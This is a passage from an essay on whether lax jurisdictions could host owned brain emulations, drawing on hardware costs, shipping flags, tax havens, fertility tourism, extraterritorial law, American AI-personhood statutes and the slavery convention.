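A host also cannot easily prove that it has deleted a file. It can show an inspector an empty drive, but copies may remain on drives elsewhere. An inspector could make the host overwrite a machine's entire memory with random numbers, but this clears only the machines the inspector knows about. There may also be many files to find. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, and any of those copies could be started again years later.

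Old copies lose commercial value. An assessor saved in one decade would not know the next decade's policies or building costs, so an owner might eventually have no reason to run her. The protecting state would still regard her as a person whom somebody could wake at any time.

### Locks, and who would hold the keys

Encryption can protect a file in storage or while it is being sent abroad. But ordinary computers have to decrypt the data before they can work on it, which exposes it to the host. Data can be kept encrypted during processing, as HavenCo hoped to offer, but this usually multiplies the computation by thousands or more, which would make something as demanding as an emulation impractical to run.

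Tying the file to particular hardware is more practical. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the owner encrypts the file so that only certain chips can decrypt it. A chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running, which lets the owner withhold the file from a machine set up to copy it. Cloud companies already sell a version of this protection. However, researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, and a host would have physical access to the chips and years to try.

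How a lock affects the emulation depends on who controls the key. If the owner does, the lock mainly protects property. It makes the file harder for the host to steal, one of the dangers of a haven without reliable courts, but it also stops a sympathetic engineer from sending a copy of the assessor to safety. If the chip manufacturer has the key, the manufacturer's government could order it to shut the emulations down or to keep them running.

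A protecting state could require everyone who scans a brain in its territory to lock the file to chips that start it only with a public agency's permission. A copy smuggled abroad would then be useless unless somebody broke the lock. But the rule would not affect files that already existed, such as the assessor's, and anyone with a single unlocked copy could make as many more as they wanted.

The agency could also make its permission expire every month, so that emulations would stop running if their host refused inspection. This would pressure the host by switching off the people the law is meant to protect. A pause might do them little harm if someone later restarted them in a better place, but they would have no say in it and no assurance of being restarted.

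Giving the emulation the key to her own file is risky because anything she remembers is in that file. A host could start a copy and try to trick or frighten her into revealing a password, then go back to the saved file and try again with a copy who remembered nothing of the first attempt. She would do better to choose trustees before her scan, perhaps in three countries, and require any two of them to unlock the file. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft and to have many ways of preventing it, but he has in mind emulations who can arrange their own security.

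### Running it far from the customer

An owner can keep copies of a file around the world, but the computers running any one emulation must be close together. Simulations typically update every neuron and synapse every tenth of a millisecond, and in that time a signal in optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres. Signals in real brains also take time to arrive, which loosens this limit somewhat. Feng and colleagues use those delays to send messages early, but some of their messages still have to arrive by the next step.

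Even within one building, communication between chips is a serious problem. A Chinese team simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs (the chips most AI systems run on), and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons blames this mainly on GPUs waiting for messages from one another. A host therefore can't easily hide an emulated person by spreading the computation over several countries, so a government trying to find her can look for a single building.

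The customer can be much further away. A signal in fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to cover 10,000 kilometres, so a question and its answer spend about 100 milliseconds in transit. An emulation running at human speed could hold a telephone conversation over that distance without much trouble. The insurers who send claims to the assessors would not notice the delay.

For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person, the same 100 milliseconds feel like 100 seconds. When she deals with ordinary people, this delay matters less than their slowness. A customer who takes ten seconds to describe a burst pipe keeps her waiting for nearly three hours of her own time, and distance adds less than two minutes. She could read a long file, write a report or design a component in one country for a customer in another, as long as she didn't need to ask many questions.

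Distance is an obstacle when an emulation has to react quickly. A fast emulation trading on a distant stock exchange would lose to a rival hosted near the exchange, and one steering a distant machine would always be responding to where the machine had been a tenth of a second earlier. Distance also makes it difficult for fast emulations to work together. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At that distance, a round trip at the speed of light takes a tenth of a millisecond, which feels to them like a tenth of a second.

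An owner of fast emulations would have to move whole teams together, and might prefer a place where many emulations already worked. A small haven could process claims for foreign insurers, but would struggle to attract a business whose staff needed to talk constantly with fast emulations in a state that protects them.

Speeds like these are a long way off. At a thousand times human speed, the computers would have only a tenth of a microsecond for each update, enough for a signal to travel 20 metres. On the machine in Shenzhen, a single hop between nodes takes about ten times as long.

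### The computers and the electricity

Schons estimates that a human-scale model of the simplest kind would need about 20,000 GPUs, and would still run slowly because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data. If each GPU draws a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, one emulation would use 20 megawatts. The firm's two hundred assessors would need 4 million GPUs and 4 gigawatts, about as much electricity as four large nuclear reactors produce.

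If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, one assessor would cost about $350 million a year, compared with the $25,000 assumed in the earlier example, and no insurer would pay that. Computing would have to become 14,000 times cheaper before the firm had a viable business to move.

Forecasts of when this might happen have a poor record. The roadmap's more optimistic projection was that a million dollars would buy enough processing for a network of simple neurons by 2019. In the 2020s, supercomputers that could come close typically cost about $600 million. A later model from the Future of Humanity Institute counted only processing, because its builders thought storage would very likely be sufficient. Since then, memory and communication have become the main limits. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and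 the speed of connections between chips by a factor of 1.4. If costs fell at the same rates, a 14,000-fold improvement would take about 17 years for processing, 41 for memory and 57 for connections.

A host with too little hardware could run its emulations slowly. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, but slowing it down saves processors and not memory, because the whole brain still has to be stored where the processors can reach it quickly. A host would also save little by giving an emulation bleak surroundings. The roadmap estimates that a convincing virtual world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of what the emulated brain needs.

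Cheaper computing would make the firm's business possible, but also make the host easier to hide. After a 14,000-fold fall in cost, two hundred assessors would need hardware that costs as much as 290 GPUs do today and fits in a large room. Inspectors would find it hard to establish that no such room exists anywhere in the world. This supports the weak version of the claim about permissive jurisdictions, that someone somewhere will own emulations.

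Hiding most of the world's emulations would be harder. Running ten million owned assessors at $25,000 each would still cost $250 billion a year in hardware and electricity. The firm could carry its mind file abroad in a suitcase, but to run ten million emulations, a permissive jurisdiction would need power stations, data centres and a steady supply of chips, which other governments might be able to withhold.

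## Whether lax jurisdictions pull others down: ships, taxes and medicine

Shipowners, multinational companies and fertility patients have all taken business to countries with looser laws. In shipping and tax, this happened on a far larger scale than with HavenCo or the pirate radio stations. These cases bear on both the middle version of the claim about permissive jurisdictions, which requires most of the business to move, and the strong version, which requires governments to loosen their laws in response.

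### Ships under foreign flags

A ship is subject mainly to the law of the country that registers it, whose flag it flies. That law determines who may work on board, what tax the owner pays and how often inspectors check the hull. Open registers accept foreign-owned ships, usually with low taxes and few limits on hiring, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". An owner can change a ship's flag with some paperwork and a fee, and the ship can keep sailing between the same ports.

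Most of the world's merchant shipping has moved to open registers. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that the ten largest hold 55 percent of merchant tonnage, with 18.1 percent in Liberia. Greek owners control more carrying capacity than owners from any other country, but only 562 of their 5,124 ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025, according to United Nations figures reported by To Vima.

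Some strict countries partly gave way. In the late 1980s Norway, Denmark and Germany each opened a second register, which let owners keep the national flag while paying foreign seafarers the wages of the seafarers' own countries. They kept their safety rules but dropped the rules that cost owners the most.

Strict registers have not all shrunk since. The Greek register recently lost 4.4 percent of its tonnage. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *Liberia strengthens top flag position while Singapore leapfrogs Hong Kong* connects this loss to competition from open flags. But Japan's register grew by 6.2 percent in the year to November 2025, and Japanese ships do well in inspections.

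### What happens when a ship enters port

A ship has to enter ports to earn money, and a port's government can inspect it whatever flag it flies. Port authorities share this work through regional agreements, including the Paris MoU for Europe and the North Atlantic and the Tokyo MOU for Asia and the Pacific. Inspectors can detain a ship until the owner repairs it, and members of the Paris MoU can ban it from their ports.

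Port inspectors enforce safety treaties and the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which entitles seafarers to a written contract, regular pay, rest, medical care and a passage home. Countries that ratify the convention promise not to treat ships from non-ratifying countries more favourably than others, so an owner gains nothing in their ports by registering a ship in a country that hasn't ratified. Liberia, which has an open register, was the first country to ratify. But the convention sets no binding minimum wage, so an owner can still save money by hiring cheaper crews.

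Inspectors detained ships in 4.18 percent of Paris MoU inspections in 2025, up from 4.03 percent the year before, and port authorities banned 19 ships (Paris MoU, 2026). Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance* lists 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections for 2025. One in ten deficiencies concerned seafarers' health, medical care, welfare or social security.

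In Asia and the Pacific, inspectors checked ships a record 35,546 times and found deficiencies 23,230 times, according to WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. A suppliers' study cited in LMITAC's *PSC detentions* (2026) counts 1,255 detentions there, up from 526 in 2021. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* says the detention rate fell in 2025 but remained above its pre-pandemic level. Inspectors concentrate on ships they consider risky, so these rates do not measure the condition of the whole fleet.

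Ships under a flag with a poor record face more inspections and longer delays, so owners have a reason to avoid the worst registers. The International Chamber of Shipping, an association of shipowners, scores flags on 19 criteria, including inspection results and treaty ratifications. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas) each had at most one bad mark. The association may favor these flags because its members use them heavily, but much of its data comes from port inspectors.

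The loosest flags have much less business. Naftemporiki's *False flags and fraudulent registries on the rise* cites an estimate that about 285 tankers were broadcasting a fraudulent or unknown flag at the end of 2025, almost 45 percent more than a year earlier. Many belong to the "shadow fleet" that carries oil in defiance of sanctions. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* counts around 62,000 ships of more than 1,000 gross tons worldwide, so the 285 tankers are less than half a percent of the total. In April 2026 a committee of the International Maritime Organization approved the first global guidelines against fraudulent registration, according to CNSS's *Cracking Down on Maritime Fraud and Flag Abuse!* (2026).

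Shipping therefore supports the middle version of the claim only if "permissive" includes registers that follow most of the safety treaties. Owners avoided taxes and high wages, but most still faced inspection.

Seafarers still suffer serious abuse. An owner who runs out of money may abandon the crew on board without pay or supplies. Such cases reached a record in 2024, according to Ship Management International's *UN report says trade policy uncertainty, geopolitical tensions*. Amendments to the labour convention now require owners to carry insurance that covers the crew's journey home and up to four months' unpaid wages. Emulations would face the same danger if their owner stopped paying the host, and a state could require a bond to keep them running until somebody found them another host.

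But port inspection has no obvious equivalent for emulations. A ship's crew arrives with the ship, so an inspector in Rotterdam can check the cabins and ask whether anyone has been paid. The two hundred emulated assessors never leave the host's building, and their decisions on burst pipes don't show whether they are free or owned.

### Profits booked where tax is low

A multinational can move its profits without moving its staff. It might give a trademark to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it. The payments shift taxable profit from the countries where the customers are to the one with the low rate. The firm in the earlier example could do the same with the assessors by having a subsidiary in the host country own them and charge the parent a high price for each decision.

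Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated how much profit moves this way by comparing the profitability of foreign-owned and local companies. In several low-tax countries, the foreign-owned companies were around ten times as profitable. Treating the excess as profit earned elsewhere, they concluded that multinationals shift 36 percent of their profits to havens. Relative to their foreign earnings, American companies shifted twice as much as others.

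Governments did respond by cutting tax rates. The average statutory corporate tax rate fell by more than half between 1985 and 2018, and Tørsløv and colleagues consider profit shifting a major cause of the fall. This is the best evidence in any of the three industries for the strong version of the claim. But the average rate was still about 24 percent in 2018, even though some havens charged nothing. Many governments also removed deductions as they cut rates, so their revenue did not fall in proportion to their rates.

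The Tax Foundation's *Missing Profits of Nations Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion* argues that the research confuses ordinary competition among developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. The think tank compares this to treating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida like people who hide income in the Cayman Islands. If it is right, governments may have cut their rates mostly to keep up with one another, and the most permissive places mattered less than the totals imply. States that protect emulations could likewise weaken their laws to compete with slightly less strict neighbours rather than with the worst haven.

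Competition is less likely to make a country drop a ban on owning emulations than one would expect from the tax figures, because a country can cut a tax rate one point at a time but must either allow ownership or forbid it. But a legislature could weaken its protections gradually, for example by narrowing the definition of an emulation, shortening required rest periods or cutting the inspectors' budget.

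The research also suggests one reason strict countries failed to stop the havens. In a 2018 draft, Tørsløv and colleagues found that tax officials in high-tax countries mostly pursue profits that companies have booked in other high-tax countries, "in effect stealing revenue from each other". A company has little reason to resist when it would pay a similar rate either way, but it will fight hard to keep money in a haven. Protecting states could make a similar mistake if each concentrated on attracting emulation businesses from the others and did nothing about the permissive host.

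### The minimum tax and its American exemption

The global minimum tax is meant to remove the reward for shifting profits. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and sets a minimum rate of 15 percent in each country where they operate. If a group books $100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent, the haven collects $5 million, and the parent company's home country can collect the $10 million needed to reach 15 percent. If the home country doesn't collect it, other countries where the group does business can.

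Leaving aside the allowances in the rules, the group pays $15 million in every case. The haven can therefore raise its own rate to 15 percent and take the extra $10 million without making the group worse off. A rate below the floor no longer attracts profits and only gives revenue to other governments.

The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies this way. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* recounts that some European Union members were still raising objections in December 2025, and that negotiators missed a deadline at the end of that year. On 5 January 2026 the 147 participating countries and territories announced a compromise. It exempts groups with American parents from both kinds of collection by other countries, for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement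 exempting US multinationals* (2026). The justification is that the United States has its own minimum tax rules. Other countries could qualify, but RSM notes that only the United States did when the deal was announced.

The compromise keeps the minimum tax but leaves out the companies that shifted the most profit relative to their foreign earnings. A haven can still tax American subsidiaries at 15 percent under its own law, but it has less reason to, because the other participating governments will no longer collect whatever it leaves untaxed.

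A protecting state could copy the mechanism with a levy on emulations owned abroad. In the earlier comparison, each assessor earned her owner $25,000 a year more in the lax country than in the strict one, so an annual levy of that amount on each assessor would cancel the advantage. But it would also bring the government $5 million a year from two hundred people whom its own law regards as enslaved, and some officials might come to depend on the money. The American exemption suggests that a levy would do little if most owners lived in a country powerful enough to negotiate its way out.

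### Travelling for treatment

Patients travel for treatment that their own country forbids, but nobody knows how many. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says there is no precise count of people who go abroad for fertility care, and groups their reasons into access, cost, regulation, and privacy and cultural comfort. Totals can exaggerate the effect of bans because they include people who travel for other reasons. The number of Americans using European fertility clinics grew by more than 37 percent in one year, according to KFF Health News' *High Fertility Costs Push Americans Abroad for IVF Treatment*, but the patients interviewed were mainly trying to save money.

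Three-person IVF is a better test because the United States does not permit it. A doctor moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg, so the child inherits a little DNA from the donor. Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go* describes how John Zhang, a New York doctor, promoted the technique until the American regulator ordered him to stop and told him that exporting the embryos was also illegal. Clinics abroad continued, and in November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of the practice, described a STAT investigation which found that clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely.

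American law has not changed in response, though some people want it to. Macintosh argues in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (2026) that the barriers harm infertile patients and that recent studies show the technique can help them. Doctors at a Ukrainian clinic had reported in 2019 that it did not improve the chances of women aged 37 and over. Britain legalised a version in 2015 to prevent inherited disease, but only under licence and after years of public consultation. The foreign trade had not yet developed, so competition from lax clinics does not explain that decision.

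Ireland's abortion law is a longer test, because it stayed strict for 35 years beside a permissive neighbour. The constitution restricted abortion severely from 1983, and thousands of women a year travelled to England. In 1992 voters added a right to travel, and they kept the restriction until a referendum in 2018. Travel gave campaigners for repeal thousands of personal stories, but it may also have helped the law last by giving many of the people it affected another option. Owners of emulations who could easily use a foreign host might likewise put little effort into repealing a ban at home.

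Surrogacy shows that a permissive country can also become stricter. India was a popular destination until reports emerged of surrogates who signed contracts they could not read and lived away from their families in "gestational dormitories". The government then banned the commercial trade, according to WomanStats' *Latest items for ACR-PRACTICE-1* (2026). But when a country changed its law, the customers and the business could move to another that still had clinics. The Pulitzer Center describes a Chinese-run operation that recruited Thai women to carry children in Georgia. A woman who wanted to go home had to pay for her journey and repay at least 70,000 baht ($2,200), which most of the women did not have.

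Parents who return from such a country bring a child with them, and courts are reluctant to harm the child by rejecting the arrangement. British judges have repeatedly recognised parents who paid a foreign surrogate more than British law allows. A court would instead protect an emulation by rejecting the arrangement. If the firm brought an owned assessor home, the law would free her, so the firm has a strong reason to keep her abroad.

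### Companies looking for somewhere to edit embryos

Several American companies have recently looked for places where they could make babies from edited embryos, which the United States and many other countries forbid. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, was working towards such a birth and searching for a country that would allow it, with the United Arab Emirates as one possibility. People familiar with the company said its executives had identified an interested couple. Preventive denied trying to produce a baby and said it was doing only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

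Business Standard (2025) reports that the Emirates permit research in this area, while one of the original reporters told KQED that embryo editing is legal there. Neither account establishes that Preventive could legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the country, because a law that allows research on embryos may not allow that.

Another company, Bootstrap Bio, was considering trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. It closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times investigation, says a competitor, Manhattan Genomics, also dissolved, after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Neither company had announced a scientific breakthrough. Bootstrap's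 founder said few investors understood the technology or how it would make money, and one venture capitalist cited ethics as a reason to stay away.

Preventive has raised almost $30 million, and Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie started a new company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein 2026) describes Origin's attempt to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. Origin is trying to change the strict country's law directly, without waiting for a haven to put pressure on it. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist who opposes these companies, told the Financial Times that they cannot be stopped.

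So far, being able to choose among permissive countries has not been enough for embryo-editing companies. They also needed scientists and investors, most of whom lived under stricter laws and worried about their reputations. This is only modest evidence about emulations, because embryo-editing companies still have no product to sell, while a host with two hundred working assessors could show investors a profit.

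### When strict rules spread

Movement between jurisdictions can also make other countries stricter. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and set out five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. Its rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Producers must also find it impractical or too expensive to make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

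Her conditions help explain why port inspection worked better than corporate taxation. A ship that calls at Rotterdam and then at Lagos has the same hull in both ports, so European rules also improve ships that serve other markets. A company, by contrast, can move its profits out of a rule's reach at almost no cost and report them in as many places as it likes.

A market made up of states that protect emulations would meet the condition about consumers but might fail the last one, because software is easy to divide. When European Union law required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, the company allowed them there but kept its old rules in most other countries. A host might try to divide its emulations in the same way.

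However, dividing people may be harder than dividing software. If the host freed one copy of the assessor so that it could sell her work in a protecting state, she would know that the other copies were still owned. She might give evidence against the host, spend her wages on lawyers for the other copies or refuse to work. The host could avoid this by using different people for the two markets, but then it could use its best assessor in only one.

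Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and companies have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, where a business faces different rules in every country. This may lead states with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, although their rivalry over the technology also pushes them towards isolation. A club of states that protect emulations would leave owners fewer nearby places to go and offer compliant hosts a larger market. But its members would have to agree on what to protect, and the cloning treaty failed for lack of such agreement.

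### Where the laxest places did well

| What helped lax jurisdictions | Ships, taxes and medicine | Emulation hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Moving costs little | True of flags and profits; patients have to travel | True of the mind file, but not of computers and power |
| Customers at home can still buy | True in all three | True unless protecting states forbid it |
| Inspectors in strict countries never see what they want to regulate | False of ships, largely true of profits and foreign clinics | True, since only the finished work crosses the border |
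| The host country earns money and few of its voters object | True of registers and tax havens; stopped being true in India | Likely while emulations have no vote and nobody sees them |
| Strict countries benefit from the leak or compete with one another | True of taxes, and of ships through cheaper freight | Likely if foreign emulations make services cheaper |

On most of these conditions, emulation hosting is closer to profit shifting than to shipping, which is a disadvantage for states that protect emulations. The main exception is hardware. A tax haven needs little more than an office and some accountants and could quickly take in another billion dollars of profit, whereas a host needs more computers and electricity for every emulation it adds.

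The fourth condition could also change quickly. Tax havens host profits, but India's dormitories housed women who could complain, and their government acted once the public heard about them. An escaped copy of the assessor could describe the host's building to journalists in the host's own country. Whether voters there would care depends partly on whether they believed she was a person.

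## Whose law follows an emulation across a border

If voters in the host country do not care about the two hundred assessors, a protecting state can still try to apply its own law to the people who own and run them. International law recognises several grounds for this. Most cover at least part of what the insurance firm has done, but they are much less help in getting a defendant into court. The ground that reaches furthest, the ban on slavery, also depends on whether an emulation is a "person", and some American states have passed laws that suggest it isn't.

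### Grounds for judging what happens abroad

In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey. A survey by the United Nations secretariat treats the judgment as the starting point for the modern rules. Under these rules, a state may not use its power inside another state's territory without permission, but its own courts have wide freedom to judge what people did elsewhere. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) explains that the state must have a real connection to the case.

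If the firm keeps the emulation's file in one country, its computers in a second and its head office in a third, the protecting state can still base a claim to jurisdiction on the firm's insurers, its directors' citizenship and the file's origin in that state.

The firm sent the file from an office in the protecting state, so it committed part of the offence there, which gives that state a territorial claim. Courts already treat fraud this way, and someone who defrauds people in another country can face trial in either place. But a territorial claim covers only what was done inside the state while the law was in force. It does not reach a competitor that moved its file abroad a month before the statute passed and has managed it from there ever since.

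A state may also regulate its nationals wherever they are. Common-law countries have mostly reserved this power for very serious crimes, such as treason, murder and bigamy, but a state that regards emulations as people would presumably count enslaving them among those crimes. A company's nationality is harder to determine, because some countries base it on where the company is registered and others on where it has its head office. The firm could also transfer the assessors to a foreign subsidiary. Several governments protested when the United States tried to control the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

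The protecting state could charge the directors personally, since they remain citizens after they move. If they live in the host country, the protecting state has to request their extradition, and extradition treaties normally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality). Owning an emulation is legal in the host country, so the request fails. The directors would still have to avoid every country that shares the protecting state's law, and each new ban would add a country to that list.

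Some states claim the right to try foreigners who harm their nationals abroad. France does this for serious offences. Germany requires that the act also be a crime where it happened, and the United Nations survey lists the same condition for Greece, Finland, Norway and Sweden. A law on the German model would not help the assessors, because the host country permits what their owner does to them. A law on the French model could work if they counted as nationals. The woman they were copied from was a citizen, but she is dead, and her copies first ran abroad. The protecting state could declare every emulation of a former citizen to be a citizen too. Other countries might reject this, since international law can require a "genuine link" between a person and the state that claims them, though the assessors' memories of growing up there might help to show one.

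A state's law can also reach conduct abroad that does damage at home. American and European competition authorities use this ground against foreign companies. If owned emulations drove down the wages of assessors in the protecting state, that loss might count as damage, though governments disagree most about this ground when the effects are only economic. This ground would justify protecting the home labour market, but not the people in the host's building, who are injured abroad. A narrower ground lets a state punish foreigners who attack its functions, for example by forging its currency. That might cover the mind file of a former diplomat whose memories include state secrets, but hardly an insurance assessor's.

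Under the last ground, universal jurisdiction, any state may try certain crimes defined by international law, even if it has no connection to them. Piracy was the first, and Oxman says the list may now include slavery, genocide, torture and war crimes. If owning emulations is slavery, the host's managers could be arrested in any country they visit. In practice, most states use this power only when a treaty provides for it or the suspect is already in the country. Belgium once gave its courts much broader powers, then cut them back under diplomatic pressure. A protecting state may call owning emulations slavery in its own statute, but that does not change the universal offence, which treaties and international law define.

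None of these grounds lets the protecting state's police enter the host's building. Governments have sometimes broken that rule, as when Israel abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960. Oxman notes that top courts in France, Israel and the United States have held that such a seizure does not prevent a trial. With emulations, police might try to take the victim instead of the defendant, by breaking into the host's network and bringing home a copy of her. This would probably count as a governmental act on foreign territory even if no officer left home, and the original would still be running. But the abduction cases suggest that a court at home might not feel obliged to send the copy back.

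The host country could also respond with legislation. Some states have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to help enforce foreign laws, and claw-back statutes, which let a company recover at home what a foreign court made it pay. Under a blocking statute, a hosting company would have to break either its own country's law by freeing the assessors or the protecting state's law by keeping them.

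### American laws on who can be a person

At least three American states have laws that deny legal personhood to AI, but their sponsors were concerned with things other than brain emulation. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the sponsor of Idaho's law warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. In Tennessee, the sponsors pointed to robot chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

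| State | Status | Excluded from personhood | Would it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI, inanimate objects, animals, "environmental elements" | Probably, as AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | AI, inanimate objects and nine other categories | Probably, as AI |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | AI, algorithms, software programs, hardware, any machine | Almost certainly |
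| Ohio | Bill | Software or machines able to simulate humanlike cognition | Almost certainly |
| Missouri | Bill | AI systems, which it declares non-sentient | Depends on how it defines AI |

An emulation would struggle to argue that Tennessee's wording, as the bill tracker FastDemocracy summarises it, doesn't cover her, since she is a software program running on hardware. In Utah and Idaho, her lawyer could argue that her intelligence is not artificial, because it came from a human brain. Neither Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) nor Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) defines artificial intelligence, but Utah does define a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. A judge who had to choose would probably class a program without a body as a machine rather than a human being.

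Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny an emulation personhood, bar any AI system from owning property, and assign whatever the system earned to the person responsible for running it. It would also void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director or manager, which would prevent an emulation from holding property through a company she controls if that company is subject to Ohio law. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) report a result similar to the bill's rule on earnings in 2020, when a court in Shenzhen granted Tencent copyright in stories written by an AI system the company had created.

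More such laws may follow. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The state had enacted very little AI regulation by June, but the sponsor hoped to revive some of his ideas (HPPR 2026, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*). A Democrat in Kentucky announced a similar proposal in September (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill before passing it and left only a general definition of "person", although the state sometimes appears on lists of those with these laws.

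These laws do not give anyone the right to own an emulation. Animals are not legal persons in these states, but cruelty laws protect them. Unless a legislature passes similar protections for emulations, whoever holds a mind file could treat it like any other software. The state would then be permissive through the kind of neglect Hanson predicted.

Utah's law could also affect emulations who are already free. It forbids courts to "recognize" personhood in AI as well as to grant it. If an emulation with citizenship in a protecting state sued a Utah company for stealing a copy of her, the court might have to treat her as having no legal personhood.

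How much a state could give her without calling her a person depends on what personhood is. In the orthodox theory Liebman describes, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so a single right would make her one. In the bundle theory, which he contrasts with it, personhood is a cluster of rights and duties, and something can have a few of them without the rest. A legislature that followed the bundle theory could forbid anyone to own, alter or delete an emulation and still deny her a vote, which would ease the worry that people might copy themselves to win elections. Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person, so it isn't clear whether a court there could recognise one such right without breaking the law.

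The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the Utah statute as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that none of these laws and bills expires or provides for scientific review. It suggests that they either lapse after ten years unless the legislature renews them or be reviewed after a finding by a body such as the National Academies. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on personhood for AI.

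The European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly so that somebody would pay for the damage they caused. The Commission did not propose one. The status would have been closer to that of a company, which people can own, than to that of a citizen.

The few American states that have legislated on the subject have so far tended not to protect emulations. Their laws matter well beyond those states, because cutting off a foreign host may depend on American banks and cloud companies.

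The federal Constitution could overrule them. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery throughout the United States and any place under its jurisdiction, and *Legal Personhood*, a series of posts about digital minds, considers whether the ban could protect them. The ban does not use the word "person". But in 2012 a federal judge in California held that the amendment protects only human beings, in a case that an animal-rights group brought against a marine park on behalf of five captive orcas. An emulation would have to persuade a court to treat her like the woman who was scanned rather than like an animal.

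### The treaty definition of slavery

Under the 1926 Slavery Convention, a person is a slave if somebody exercises over them "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Governments reused this definition, in substance, in a second treaty in 1956 and in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

Allain (2007) stresses that the test for slavery is whether someone exercises the powers of an owner, even if nobody is an owner in law. If legal ownership were required, slavery would have ceased to exist in law when the last country stopped recognising it. *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*, by the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, develop the same idea, defining slavery as control over a person that takes away most of their liberty, combined with an intent to exploit them by using, managing, selling or disposing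 of them. The firm does nearly all of this to the assessors. Its host could not escape the definition by calling the arrangement a software licence.

The convention also bans the slave trade. Its text, in the Office of the Historian's *Treaty Series No. 778*, defines that trade separately from slavery and includes the transport of slaves. Sending a mind file abroad might count as transport, but a court would have to decide whether a file that nobody is running is a slave or only the means of making one.

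International lawyers class the ban on slavery as a peremptory norm, which no treaty can set aside. In 1970 the International Court of Justice listed protection from slavery among the duties that every state owes to all the others. If the ban covers emulations, a permissive jurisdiction violates international law regardless of its own statutes.

The first argument for leaving emulations out is that the delegates of 1926 were thinking about human beings, and the 1970 judgment speaks of the rights of "the human person". Lawyers who have considered emulation most often tie personhood to having a body and being the biological descendant of human parents, according to IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded*. The statute of the International Criminal Court also forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, and a host's manager could fairly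 argue that he had no warning that software could count as a slave.

Lawyers on the other side would point out that the treaty uses the word "person", not "human being". In a 2009 case about navigation on a river between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that general words in a long-lasting treaty can change in meaning, so a right to trade agreed in 1858 now included carrying tourists. The treaty's purpose also supports their case. States adopted it partly to override laws that classified some people as property, so a host country's classification should not settle who counts as a person. An emulation can also describe her life before the scan and ask a judge to let her go.

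Or she could argue that she is the same person as the woman who died, who was plainly human. But then a court would have to accept that two hundred individuals are one legal person who already has a death certificate and whose heirs have divided her estate. The court would find it easier to treat each of them as a new person with the dead woman's memories.

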